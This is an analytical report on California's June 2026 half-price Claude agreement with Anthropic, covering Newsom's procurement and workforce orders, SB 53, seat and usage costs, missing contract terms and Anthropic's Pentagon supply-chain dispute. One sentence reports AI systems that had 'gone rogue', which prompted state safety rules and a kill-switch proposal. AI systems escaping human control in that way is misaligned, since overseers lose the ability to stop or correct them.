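# California as regulator and customer of AI companies: Newsom and the Anthropic Claude agreement of June 2026

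## What happened in June and July 2026, and who was involved

California regulates artificial intelligence companies and also buys from them. On 29 June 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced an agreement that lets the state's agencies, cities and counties buy Claude at half price. Claude is an AI assistant that drafts text, summarises documents, analyses information and writes software in response to requests typed in ordinary language. Its maker, the San Francisco company Anthropic, trains some of the most capable AI models in the world, so it is also subject to SB 53, California's 2025 safety law for companies that train such models. Four days before the announcement, Newsom's administration had opened a public dashboard for detecting job losses from AI. On 1 July, the news outlet Semafor described the agreement and the dashboard as signs of a problem for politicians in many states, who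 want to restrain technology companies while relying more and more on AI products.

### From the procurement order to the Claude announcement

The sequence begins on Monday 30 March 2026, when Newsom signed an executive order on procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services. In the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) he gave agencies 120 days to recommend certifications in which companies hoping to sell to the state would explain their safeguards against misuse. On the same timetable he told agencies to give state employees access to vetted generative AI tools, the sort that produce text, images or code. The press release, the California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), advertised stricter vetting of vendors and wider use by the state side by side. So the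 tension that drew comment in the summer was already there in one document in the spring. (Anyone looking the order up may meet another date. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* lists it under 20 March, but the signed text reads 30 March.)

On Thursday 21 May, Newsom signed a second order, this one about work. According to *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026), he told agencies to explore severance standards, support for displaced workers and ways for employees to own a share of the companies they work for. He also asked for a dashboard showing AI's effects across sectors.

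That dashboard, the AI-Unemployment Tracker, went live on Thursday 25 June. Researchers at the UCLA site of the California Policy Lab developed it with the Employment Development Department, which handles unemployment insurance. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), describes the tracker as an early warning system with monthly updates. It reports no statewide rise in unemployment claims from the occupations most exposed to AI, though claims had risen among some groups of workers in those occupations.

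Newsom announced the Claude agreement the following Monday, 29 June. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), he said that AI "should not replace the human work of government". Kate Jensen, Anthropic's Head of Americas, spoke for the company. Nick Maduros, secretary of the Government Operations Agency, and Chris Given, the state's chief information officer and director of the California Department of Technology (CDT), spoke for the state. CDT runs the portal through which agencies can order Claude. Its *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), published on 8 July, describes a central programme through which departments may buy Claude at the reduced price. Newsom had announced an offer to agencies, and it was not yet known how much they would buy.

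The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) wrongly dates Newsom's announcement of the deal to Sunday. The governor's release is dated Monday, and StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* also gives Monday. The Next Web's more important error is calling the deal the first major commercial agreement to emerge from the March order's framework for vendors. The recommendations for that framework were due 120 days after 30 March, on 28 July, so they were not yet due when Newsom announced the purchase.

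### Semafor's item of 1 July

Semafor's two-paragraph newsletter item *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) contrasts the Anthropic deal with the plan to track AI-related job losses and calls the contrast a sign of "a political conundrum sweeping state capitols". It says politicians are trying to rein in the power of technology companies while increasingly relying on AI products. It adds that Newsom is also trying not to alienate the country's most powerful companies, and donors, as he prepares to run for president in 2028.

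Semafor cites research by Ramp, a financial technology firm, and Revelio, which tracks workforces. The research compared companies' spending on AI with changes in their headcount and found that heavy adopters had increased hiring. Semafor also reports the dashboard's mixed early findings and concludes that voters' fear of job losses is real for politicians like Newsom even if the large losses have not occurred.

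The Semafor item describes Newsom's position fairly enough, but it gives very little evidence for its claim about the country. It names no other state or governor, and no purchase outside California. It also names no donor, gives no sums, and cites no decision that Newsom took or avoided with donors in mind. The claim could still be true. StateScoop mentioned in its report on the Claude deal that Maryland had announced a similar arrangement with Anthropic the year before. But Maryland would face the same conundrum only if it were also trying to restrain Anthropic.

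Comparing the Claude agreement with the dashboard of unemployment claims is also a poor way to show a conflict between buying from a company and regulating it, because the dashboard places no duty on Anthropic or any other AI company. The dashboard does show that the administration takes the worry about jobs seriously, and it is in some tension with the promise that Claude will make state workers faster. A better comparison would be between the agreement and the laws and orders that apply to AI developers.

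### Who holds which powers in California

"California" here means several actors who answer to different bosses: the officials who buy software, the legislators who write the laws and the attorney general who enforces them in court.

Newsom, a Democrat who took office in 2019, heads the executive branch. The state constitution gives the governor "supreme executive power" and the right to demand information from executive agencies about their work (Ballotpedia, *Article V, California Constitution*). *The Executive Branch*, a 2016 guide from the California State Assembly, adds that the governor supervises executive officers, appoints many of them subject to state Senate confirmation, and makes policy through executive orders. The Government Operations Agency and CDT are both part of the executive branch, so Newsom's administration could decide whether to buy Claude without a new law.

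The legislature passes California's laws. The governor can propose and lobby for bills and can sign or veto them, but a two-thirds vote in each house overrides a veto. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill tougher than SB 53, which he signed the following year. In September 2026 he instructed state agencies to draft new AI safety rules after alarm over incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. The instructions revived the vetoed bill's idea of a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down in an emergency.

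A third office, the attorney general's, handles most court cases. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and the constitution makes that person the state's chief law officer. But the constitution also makes the role "subject to the powers and duties of the Governor", and when the office falls vacant, the governor nominates a replacement for the legislature to confirm. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's guide to state offices, Newsom appointed the current attorney general, Rob Bonta, to fill a vacancy in April 2021, and Bonta won a full term in 2022. Still, a separately elected attorney general can sue a company whose products the governor's departments use every day.

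These arrangements leave the governor as the only official with a direct role in both the purchase and the rules. The legislature can pass a law that Anthropic dislikes without having negotiated prices with the company, and the attorney general does not run the technology portal. If being a customer softens California's treatment of AI companies, the effect is most likely to appear in the governor's vetoes, the wording of his orders and how vigorously his agencies carry them out.

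Newsom will hold these powers only until 4 January 2027, because the state constitution limits governors to two terms and starts a new term on the Monday after 1 January. On 3 November 2026, voters chose Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, to succeed him over the Republican Steve Hilton. Kuang (2026), in *It's official*, judged it unlikely that the state would depart much from Newsom's policies under Becerra. Her examples were housing, energy and the state's disputes with the Trump administration, so applying her judgement to AI is only a reasonable guess. She also described Becerra as risk-averse and wary of sweeping promises, which may matter for AI policy, where Newsom liked to announce that California was first.

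### Procurement, executive orders and frontier developers

Procurement covers how a government chooses suppliers, what it demands of them and what it pays. Under a central agreement such as the one for Claude, the state settles a price with the company, and each department can then order at that price without a long negotiation of its own. Governments usually make such agreements because they save time and money. Procurement can also serve as a soft form of regulation, because a buyer may attach conditions that no law imposes. Newsom's March order calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". However, a company that finds the conditions too burdensome can avoid them by choosing not to sell to the state.

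The California Department of Technology describes the governor's executive orders as "policy directives to state agencies". Newsom's May order required state departments to review severance policies, but it did not require private employers to pay laid-off workers more. The March order ends by stating that it is not intended to create rights enforceable against the state in court. The law firm Akin Gump told its clients in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order lacks the force of law and tries to work through California's purchasing power instead. Orders can lead to binding rules later if agencies already have the legal authority to make them or the legislature grants it. A new governor can rescind a predecessor's order without asking the legislature.

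California regulates Anthropic, its supplier, as a "frontier developer", a term defined in SB 53, the Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The act, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose system that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second and running continuously, would need about 116 days to perform that many. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

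A threshold like this applies to only a few very large software companies. Anthropic does not dispute that it is one of them. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published less than two weeks before the law took effect, it counted itself among the "frontier AI developers" and said that it had endorsed the bill. Anthropic had therefore publicly favoured the main law that governs it six months before the agreement to supply Claude to the state.

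### Leverage, dependence and ambition

The March order is based on the assumption that buying from AI companies gives California leverage over them. A convincing example would be a company that changed its conduct to win or keep the state's business when no law required it to. The half-price offer shows that the state could get a good price, or that Anthropic badly wanted the customer, but not whether California could get the company to accept a safeguard it would otherwise refuse.

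A discount can also make a government dependent on its supplier. Cheap access and free training bring employees to a product, departments build their routines around it, and after a few years changing suppliers means retraining people and rebuilding systems. This problem, called vendor lock-in, is common with government software of every kind. With a frontier developer, officials who need the product may also hesitate to penalise the company behind it. California had begun to use Claude before the statewide deal. One of the uses the Governor's Office listed was Engaged California, an online platform for public deliberation, and in May the administration had invited residents to use it to discuss AI's effects on their lives. This falls some way short of dependence, but it means that Anthropic's software had a part in running the forum where the state asks the public what to do about AI.

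Newsom's presidential prospects might alter either of these effects, or neither. The Next Web also reported that observers widely expect him to run in 2028. As a candidate, he may need money from the technology industry, which would give him a reason to go easy on it, but he may also need votes from people worried about their jobs, which would give him a reason to be seen as tough on it. Almost any decision he makes could be explained afterwards by one of these motives, so a useful test has to examine particular decisions and consider other explanations for them. The change of governor on 4 January 2027 may help a little, because Becerra will then direct the agencies that buy Claude and decide which AI bills to sign, while Newsom, if he runs, will be campaigning on his earlier record.

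## The Claude agreement: what California buys and on what terms

Each state or local body decides whether Claude is worth the money, and officials announced no minimum order. Those that buy it also get free training for employees, technical help, and advice from Anthropic's developers on fitting Claude into their work.

### How Anthropic became the supplier

The purchase began well before Newsom's March order on vendor certifications. In 2025 he signed Executive Order N-30-25 on government efficiency, under which CDT started building shared technology contracts and a marketplace where departments could find business tools. CDT named the program Statewide Information Technology Shared Services, or SITeS.

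CDT opened the competition for AI tools on 12 December 2025 with an invitation to negotiate, in which companies submit proposals and the state bargains over them instead of accepting the lowest bid. CDT wanted discounts settled in advance and packages built around particular needs, such as data security, according to a copy of the notice on the tender-tracking site BidPulsar (*Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions*, 2025). CDT also referred to the "selected Proposer(s)", which allowed for several winners. According to Starbridge (2025), another tender tracker, companies had to meet requirements on security and where they would keep the state's data, and show that other customers already used their products.

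CDT first asked for proposals by 20 January. It then moved the deadline several times while it answered companies' questions and revised the technical requirements. BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025) gives the final date as 31 March 2026. Newsom signed the March order the day before, so the order did not create this competition, though CDT could have asked for further safeguards in the three months of negotiations that followed.

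So Anthropic won its contract through a process that was open to its rivals. The notices predate the decision, so they don't show who else applied or how the California Department of Technology (CDT) compared the proposals. Other companies now sell similar tools to the state. By 3 November 2026, the *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an online catalogue for departments, listed six suppliers and six products under general productivity tools. The catalogue covers "various CDT statewide contracts", so the count doesn't show how many of the six sell through SITeS, but a department looking for a general-purpose assistant probably has alternatives to Claude.

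State departments could already get AI productivity tools by other routes when the Governor's Office called Claude the first one available to all state agencies. The California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert* of July 2025 explained that departments could get Claude through an existing cloud contract with Amazon, or shop in a separate state marketplace of pre-approved cloud services. Some local governments had bought directly from Anthropic. Orange County awarded the company a $72,000 contract without competition for Claude licences from August 2025 to July 2028, according to the procurement tracker Govly's *Claude 3 AI Software Licenses*. The new agreement offers all of these buyers one negotiated price and a shorter ordering process.

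### How a department places an order

The California Department of Technology (CDT) told departments about the SITeS contracts on the day of Newsom's announcement. Its notice, *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026), described them as contracts for "low-risk general office productivity solutions". CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* gives the detailed steps.

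A department first reads the supplier's contract and the user instructions, which CDT posts on its procurement site and on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website. If the department answers directly to the governor, it must then assess the risk of its planned use. CDT has a form for typical office uses such as drafting, summarising, translating and scheduling. A department that rates its use as low risk keeps the completed form in case of an audit and goes ahead. CDT instructs it not to send the form in.

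If a use carries moderate or high risk, the department must submit a fuller assessment to CDT and wait for its recommendations. If the risk is high, it must also consult CDT. The department then sends CDT an order request, Form 20A. Cities and counties use the same order form and pay the same price, but CDT only encourages them, and state bodies outside the governor's direct authority, to assess the risks.

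StateScoop reported that the state would evaluate uses of the technology case by case under its AI policies. For the low-risk work that SITeS is meant for, the department that wants the product does the evaluation. This is reasonable enough for tidying up memos, since central review of every such use would take up much of the time the contract saves. But it relies on departments to rate their own plans honestly and to notice when the work changes. An employee who has Claude for summarising reports could paste in the details of a benefits claim, and CDT would have no form on file to check this against.

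### What half price means for 1,000 users

On 1 July, a release on the California Governor's Office website advertised Claude at "a 50% discounted price". By 30 August, the wording had changed to a 50% discount "per seat". A seat is one person's licence to use the software, and the added words could greatly change the bill.

The difference comes from the way Anthropic charges large organisations. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, a customer pays an annual fee for each seat, which covers access only. Anthropic charges separately for everything employees do with Claude, based on the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, Anthropic previously offered these customers a flat fee of up to $200 per user per month with some usage included, then moved to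 a $20 monthly seat fee plus usage. The software vendor Morph gave the same $20 price in a guide last checked in November 2026.

A department with 1,000 users would need this kind of plan, because Anthropic limits its cheaper Team plan to 150 seats. At the public price of $20 a month, 1,000 seats cost $240,000 a year. The half-price discount lowers that to $120,000. When the discount ends, the fee returns to $240,000 if Anthropic has not changed its list price.

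Usage costs extra, beyond the seat price. The table below assumes that the discount applies only to seats and that the state pays the public rate for usage. The usage figures are illustrative, since office workers vary widely in how much they use such a tool.

| Usage per user per month | Yearly bill at list price | Yearly bill with half-price seats | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240,000 | $120,000 | 50% |
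| $20 | $480,000 | $360,000 | 25% |
| $50 | $840,000 | $720,000 | 14% |

The discount saves $120,000 in every case, so the saving is a smaller share of the bill when people use Claude more. When the discount ends, the department pays list price. With usage of $20 a month, its bill rises by a third, from $360,000 to $480,000.

Programmers can push the total much higher. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, costs an average of $13 per developer per active day, according to Anthropic documentation cited by Morph. A hundred state programmers using it at that rate on 220 days a year would run up $286,000, more than the full list price of seats for the whole department. Anthropic also charges 10% more for usage on its recent models when a customer requires all processing to take place inside the United States. If the state's rules on data location led a department to choose that setting,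 a usage bill of $240,000 would rise by $24,000.

A department can control its costs by setting spending limits for the whole organisation or for individual employees. It can also buy fewer seats, since it owes the seat fee even for employees who never log in. The free training helps too, because employees who know how to use Claude are less likely to waste it. But if the state pays for usage in the usual way, training that gets employees to use Claude more will also increase Anthropic's revenue.

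All these sums are based on public prices, and California may have negotiated lower ones. What the state pays with a 50% discount also depends on the starting price, and Anthropic reserves the right to change its plans and prices for ordinary customers. A state contract could fix the starting price for several years, but officials did not say at the announcement whether this one does.

### Terms missing from the announcement

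Newsom presented the agreement to the public without the details a taxpayer would need to judge it. The Governor's Office did not give its total value, its end date or the price after the discount ends, and it left out the terms on data, termination and liability. These details may still be available, since CDT directs buyers to the supplier contracts on Cal eProcure and its procurement site.

The agreement may have no fixed total value. If departments are free to order nothing, the state can estimate its spending or set a ceiling, but it cannot know the total in advance. Starbridge reported that CDT expected contracts to last three years, with two optional one-year extensions. If the signed contract follows that plan, it could last until the middle of 2031. The discount could end before the contract does, so a department planning its budget would want to know both end dates.

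California has standard data clauses that it can add to AI contracts. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions* require a supplier to protect the state's data, and the prompts that employees type, from unauthorised use and disclosure. The supplier must also give the state reasonable access to security logs at no charge. When officials announced the deal, they did not say whether the Claude contract contains these clauses. Anthropic sells features that would help a department comply with them. *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists several, including audit logs, control over how long Anthropic retains data, and encryption keys that the customer manages. A department still has to turn on such features and configure them correctly, whereas a contract clause would bind Anthropic from the start.

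Liability matters most where a mistake could harm a resident. StateScoop reported that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy when they use generative AI. So if an employee relies on a wrong answer from Claude and a family loses a benefit, the family's complaint is with the agency. The contract determines whether the agency can recover any of the cost from Anthropic. Its exit terms affect how easily a department can move its records and working methods to another supplier.

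### What agencies do with Claude

The Governor's Office named several existing uses. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driving licences, uses Claude to improve customer service and shorten waiting times. The Department of Health Care Services uses it in internal work that supports Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use Claude Code and Claude Security to find weaknesses in the state's software, decide which are most urgent, and repair them.

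These statements describe what agencies hope to achieve. Neither the Governor's Office nor the California Department of Technology, which repeated the list on 8 July, gave DMV waiting times from before and after the department adopted Claude, or the number of flaws found and repaired. Both would be fairly easy to measure. The Medicaid work is harder to judge, because "internal workflows" could mean anything from formatting documents to summarising the cases of people who need treatment, and an error in a case summary would matter far more.

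Several of the named uses also look quite different from the low-risk office work for which CDT designed the SITeS contracts. Agencies started these projects before the agreement, so they must have obtained Claude in some other way, and departments might need CDT's review before ordering Claude for similar projects. The security work may have another source of support. StateScoop reported that in June Anthropic launched a $15 million cyber defence programme that gives state and local governments credits to use Claude, and that California and Texas were the first states to join. California is therefore receiving some of Anthropic's services free while paying for others.

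The remaining examples are the online forum Engaged California and Poppy, an assistant for state employees. The Governor's Office said the state used Claude in developing Poppy, which had been in pilot testing since September 2025, according to StateScoop. According to *Meet Poppy*, from the California Department of Technology (CDT), the assistant gives employees access to leading models from different companies and lets them compare answers side by side. Poppy runs on a cloud service that CDT manages, concentrates its web searches on official California sites, and does not use employees' material to train models. A tool like this lets employees switch between companies' models without learning a new product, an option that the direct purchase of Claude does not offer.

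The state had also tested competing models before. In May 2024, the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024) announced trials with five vendors, which would draw on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The trials covered customer service, health facility inspections, traffic congestion, road safety and help for people who speak other languages. Each addressed a defined problem, so its success or failure is easier to recognise than that of a general assistant that employees use for whatever they like.

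Neither announcement gives the number of departments, cities or counties that have ordered Claude under the agreement, or the number of seats they have bought. CDT should be able to supply a count of orders, since both state and local buyers send their forms to it. Without that count, the named uses show that some agencies had adopted Claude before the discount, but not whether the discount persuaded any others to adopt it.

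### Earlier agreements to train students and workers

California had made several earlier agreements with technology companies that involved no purchase. Newsom signed one with the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2024, centred on the community colleges. A year later, *Governor Newsom partners with world's leading tech companies* (California Governor's Office, 2025) announced four more, with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft, to help prepare students and teachers for work with AI at no cost to the state or to schools. The Governor's Office said the programmes would widen access for more than two million students in high schools, community colleges and the California State University system.

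Google offered a course on writing AI prompts and another for teachers. Adobe offered classroom versions of its design and document software. IBM focused on the community colleges, with short certificates and plans for regional AI laboratories. Microsoft had already trained college staff in AI, cybersecurity and its Copilot assistant. The offers were optional for schools and colleges.

The state and the companies recorded these commitments in memorandums of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do and usually create few duties that a court would enforce. Under the Claude agreement, a department spends public money and receives a service on contractual terms. It can dispute a bill, or decline to renew and buy elsewhere, while a college unhappy with a free course can do little except stop using it.

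The companies also benefit from free training, because students who learn on Adobe's software or Microsoft's Copilot may later ask their employers, some of which will be state departments, for the same products. Google's course on writing instructions is an exception, since Google designed it to apply to any company's AI.

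## The state's conditions for companies that sell it AI

Newsom announced the Claude agreement 91 days after signing Executive Order N-5-26, his March procurement order. The order gave his departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend which safeguards AI companies should have to explain before selling to the state. California therefore agreed a price for Claude before it had decided what to ask of companies like Anthropic. This did not violate the order, because it also told agencies to get AI tools to their employees and required fewer steps to do so.

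### The clauses of Executive Order N-5-26

Newsom first told CDT and the Department of General Services (DGS), which oversees much of the state's purchasing, to recommend new vendor certifications. These would cover illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; harmful bias in AI models; and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

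A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards. Newsom set no minimum standard, so unless DGS and CDT recommended one, a company with weak safeguards could in principle pass by describing them accurately. But a company that misrepresented its safeguards could face action under existing laws on false claims and fraud in government contracting, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Newsom also asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the rules under which California suspends contractors or declares them ineligible. He wanted to stop state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Losing the right to bid would be a much heavier burden than filling in a form, but few companies are likely to lose it. Because a court finding would be required, a lawsuit or newspaper investigation would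 not be enough, and a company that settled before judgment would probably stay eligible.

A separate clause covers supply-chain-risk designations, federal labels that restrict the use of a company's products in defence contracting. Newsom told the state's chief information security officer, who works at CDT, to review any new designations and decide whether they were proper. Ropes & Gray said many readers saw this as a response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

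Most of the remaining instructions concern the state's own use of AI. Newsom told agencies to give employees access to vetted generative AI tools, expand training with industry's help, and share advice on buying AI responsibly. He asked for a pilot website or app that would use AI to guide residents through services for events such as a disaster or a job search. He also wanted a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data, and guidance on watermarking images and video that they make or heavily alter with AI.

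These clauses are worded more firmly than those on vendors. Within 120 days, agencies had to "facilitate" access to AI tools, "develop" the pilot and "publish" the toolkit, but they had only to "submit recommendations" about certifications and exclusions. They could have met every deadline in the order and put more AI into state offices without placing any new duties on suppliers.

Newsday described the order's broader purpose as placing guardrails on state employees' use of AI while encouraging them to speed it up. These aims are compatible, and a government that plans to use more AI has more reason to vet the companies that sell it, though vetting is most effective before the purchase.

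### Recommendations, not requirements

In the order, Newsom asked state departments for recommendations on certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting where existing procurement law allowed. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explained, the order created no immediately binding obligations for private companies. Before any vendor had to sign a certification, the departments would have to recommend one, Newsom would have to accept it, and officials would have to write it into the contracting process. Some accounts make the order sound stricter than it was. The law firm Wiley, for example, wrote in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* that agencies "must develop new procurement certifications" within 120 days.

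It is unclear how far this process got. Newsom told the departments to send him their recommendations and did not tell them to publish anything, so they could have met the deadline without the public knowing. His later statements give little sign that he adopted the results. On 12 August, two weeks after the deadline, his office published *California’s latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (Governor of California, 2026). It promoted the Claude agreement and mentioned his 2023 and 2026 orders on using generative AI in government, but not vendor certifications.

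The preamble to Newsom's September order on AI safety, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), lists what his administration had produced in response to his 2023 order on AI, including purchasing guidelines, reports and pilot projects. For the March order, it describes only what he had directed his administration to do.

NationGraph, which counts government tenders, gives a very different account in *California’s AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in*. It wrote that DGS and CDT had set certification standards and that vendors unable to meet them would be ineligible for California contracts, but it cited no state document for either claim. Its main evidence was that public bodies in California issued nine AI-related requests for proposals in the 30 days to 27 August, compared with an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year. NationGraph inferred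 that agencies had been waiting for the new rules.

The inference is weak. The four buyers that NationGraph named are all local bodies: the Alameda housing authority, the Los Angeles building department, the Los Angeles County sanitation districts and the San Diego police. Newsom addressed his order to state agencies, so these buyers had no obvious reason to wait for it. Nine tenders is also a small number, and NationGraph counted 17 in July 2025, long before the order.

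There is no good evidence that California adopted the certifications or that Anthropic has had to complete one. The California Department of Technology's procedure for buying through SITeS mentions no vendor certification. Its references include Newsom's 2023 order on AI and his 2025 order on efficiency but not the March order.

Even if Newsom had adopted certifications in August, they might not have applied to Anthropic for some time. Akin Gump noted that the order applies going forward and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. If Anthropic's contract has the three-year term that CDT planned, the state may have no routine opportunity to ask for a certification until 2029, when it would decide whether to extend the contract. The state could ask earlier, but that might require Anthropic to agree to amend the contract.

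California had some conditions for AI vendors before the March order. In its *Procurement Guidance for all LPA Purchases*, the California Department of General Services (DGS) told departments buying through certain statewide agreements to collect a disclosure form and fact sheet on generative AI from each bidder. A bidder that left out the form could not win. DGS revised its AI purchasing rules again in early 2025, in its *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases*, to carry out parts of Newsom's 2023 order. The disclosure form is a modest requirement, but DGS could make a certification a condition of bidding in the same way.

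### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

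On 27 February, Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

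Federal law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system or spy on it. Akin Gump said that no American company had received the label before Anthropic. In Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei said that the label covered Claude only where customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Under either interpretation, California's motor vehicle department could use Claude.

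Anthropic had to go to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It challenged the designation under a defence procurement statute in the federal district court in San Francisco, and the one under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported, and temporarily stopped the government from enforcing the designation. Newsom signed his procurement order four days later. The Trump administration appealed that week, but in August the San Francisco court found the designation unlawful.

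The judges in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a national-security risk covered by the law.

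The two courts reached opposite results, but they ruled on different statutes, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

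### How the review clause favours a company like Anthropic

Under Newsom's order, the state's security officer reviews new federal designations of companies. If the officer finds a designation improper, DGS and CDT must issue guidance so that departments can "continue to easily procure from that company". The governor's office said this would let California separate its purchasing approvals from the federal government's if needed, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported.

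The clause can help a company but contains nothing that would harm it. Newsom did not say what should happen if the security officer agreed with the federal government, and he did not define "improper". Guidance from the state could be useful even when the federal label places no legal limit on a state purchase, because a cautious official who had read that the Pentagon considered Claude a security risk might avoid it. A statement from CDT would help that official justify buying it.

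Newsom's order was also more likely to help Anthropic than to hurt it, because the subjects he chose for the certifications would suit the company. Anthropic had just lost a large federal contract partly because it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, so it could easily answer a question about preventing unlawful surveillance. Surveillance is an obvious thing for a state to ask about, so this doesn't prove that Newsom designed the certifications for Anthropic.

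The review clause may not cover the dispute that seems to have inspired it. Newsom told the security officer to examine "any new designations", but Hegseth had made his about four weeks before the order. Newsday took the clause to apply the next time the federal government labels a company. A lawyer could argue that the Pentagon made a new designation when it reaffirmed the old one in June, though the argument looks strained.

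The clause seems to have played no part in the negotiations over Claude. Chris Given, the director of CDT, told Politico that the designation "just didn't come up", according to The Next Web. The outlet added that a federal judge had blocked the designation, but that was true only of the designation at issue in San Francisco. The designation under the 2018 law was in force when Newsom announced the agreement, and the Pentagon had reaffirmed it that month.

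Given's account is plausible, because the federal label did not restrict purchases by a state. CDT's security officer could also have examined the matter without raising it with Anthropic. The silence is still a little surprising, because a customer about to offer an assistant to every state agency would normally want to ask why another large customer had called it a security risk, even if it expected an unconvincing answer.

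### Buying as a form of regulation

Regulating through purchasing is attractive mainly because it is fast. A state can already set terms for its own contracts, so a governor can add conditions that fit existing procurement law without waiting for the legislature. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that California was using procurement "as a policy lever". He said that a company that wanted to sell to such a large economy would have to demonstrate basic responsible practices.

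The federal government may also find it harder to override purchasing conditions with federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to do so. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome, but proposed leaving states in control of their own "procurement and use of AI". Newsom signed his order ten days later. Ropes & Gray thought he had designed it to fit this exception.

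California's conditions could still be challenged despite the exception. Cleary Gottlieb's *California issues executive order on procurement* warned that opponents might attack them as "onerous" under Trump's December order. Akin Gump thought the review of federal designations arguably raised questions of pre-emption too, because a state official would be second-guessing a national-security decision. Trump had also signalled that states with onerous AI laws could lose some federal funding, including money for broadband, a threat that can put pressure on a state before any court has ruled.

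Supporters also expect the conditions to spread beyond California. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal on procurement, predicted that the state's terms would probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. A company that has written a policy for one big customer may find it easier to apply it to everyone. The journal made this prediction in May, before the recommendations were due, and it can't be tested until California requires vendors to make certifications.

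But a developer with millions of users in California and no state contract could ignore the certifications, whereas SB 53 applies to large developers whether or not they sell to the state. Several policy specialists told Axios that the March order might lack strong legal force, though they expected it to influence companies that wanted California's business. The companies' response in April was mild. Google and Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI said it was glad to see Newsom "continuing to lead on AI". The companies may have expected the certifications to be only a small burden.

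The method also depends on the state being willing to refuse a product it wants, and refusal may not change a company's conduct even when the customer is very large. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic change its terms and ended the relationship when the company said no. It signed a deal with OpenAI instead. Anthropic kept its terms, although it told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

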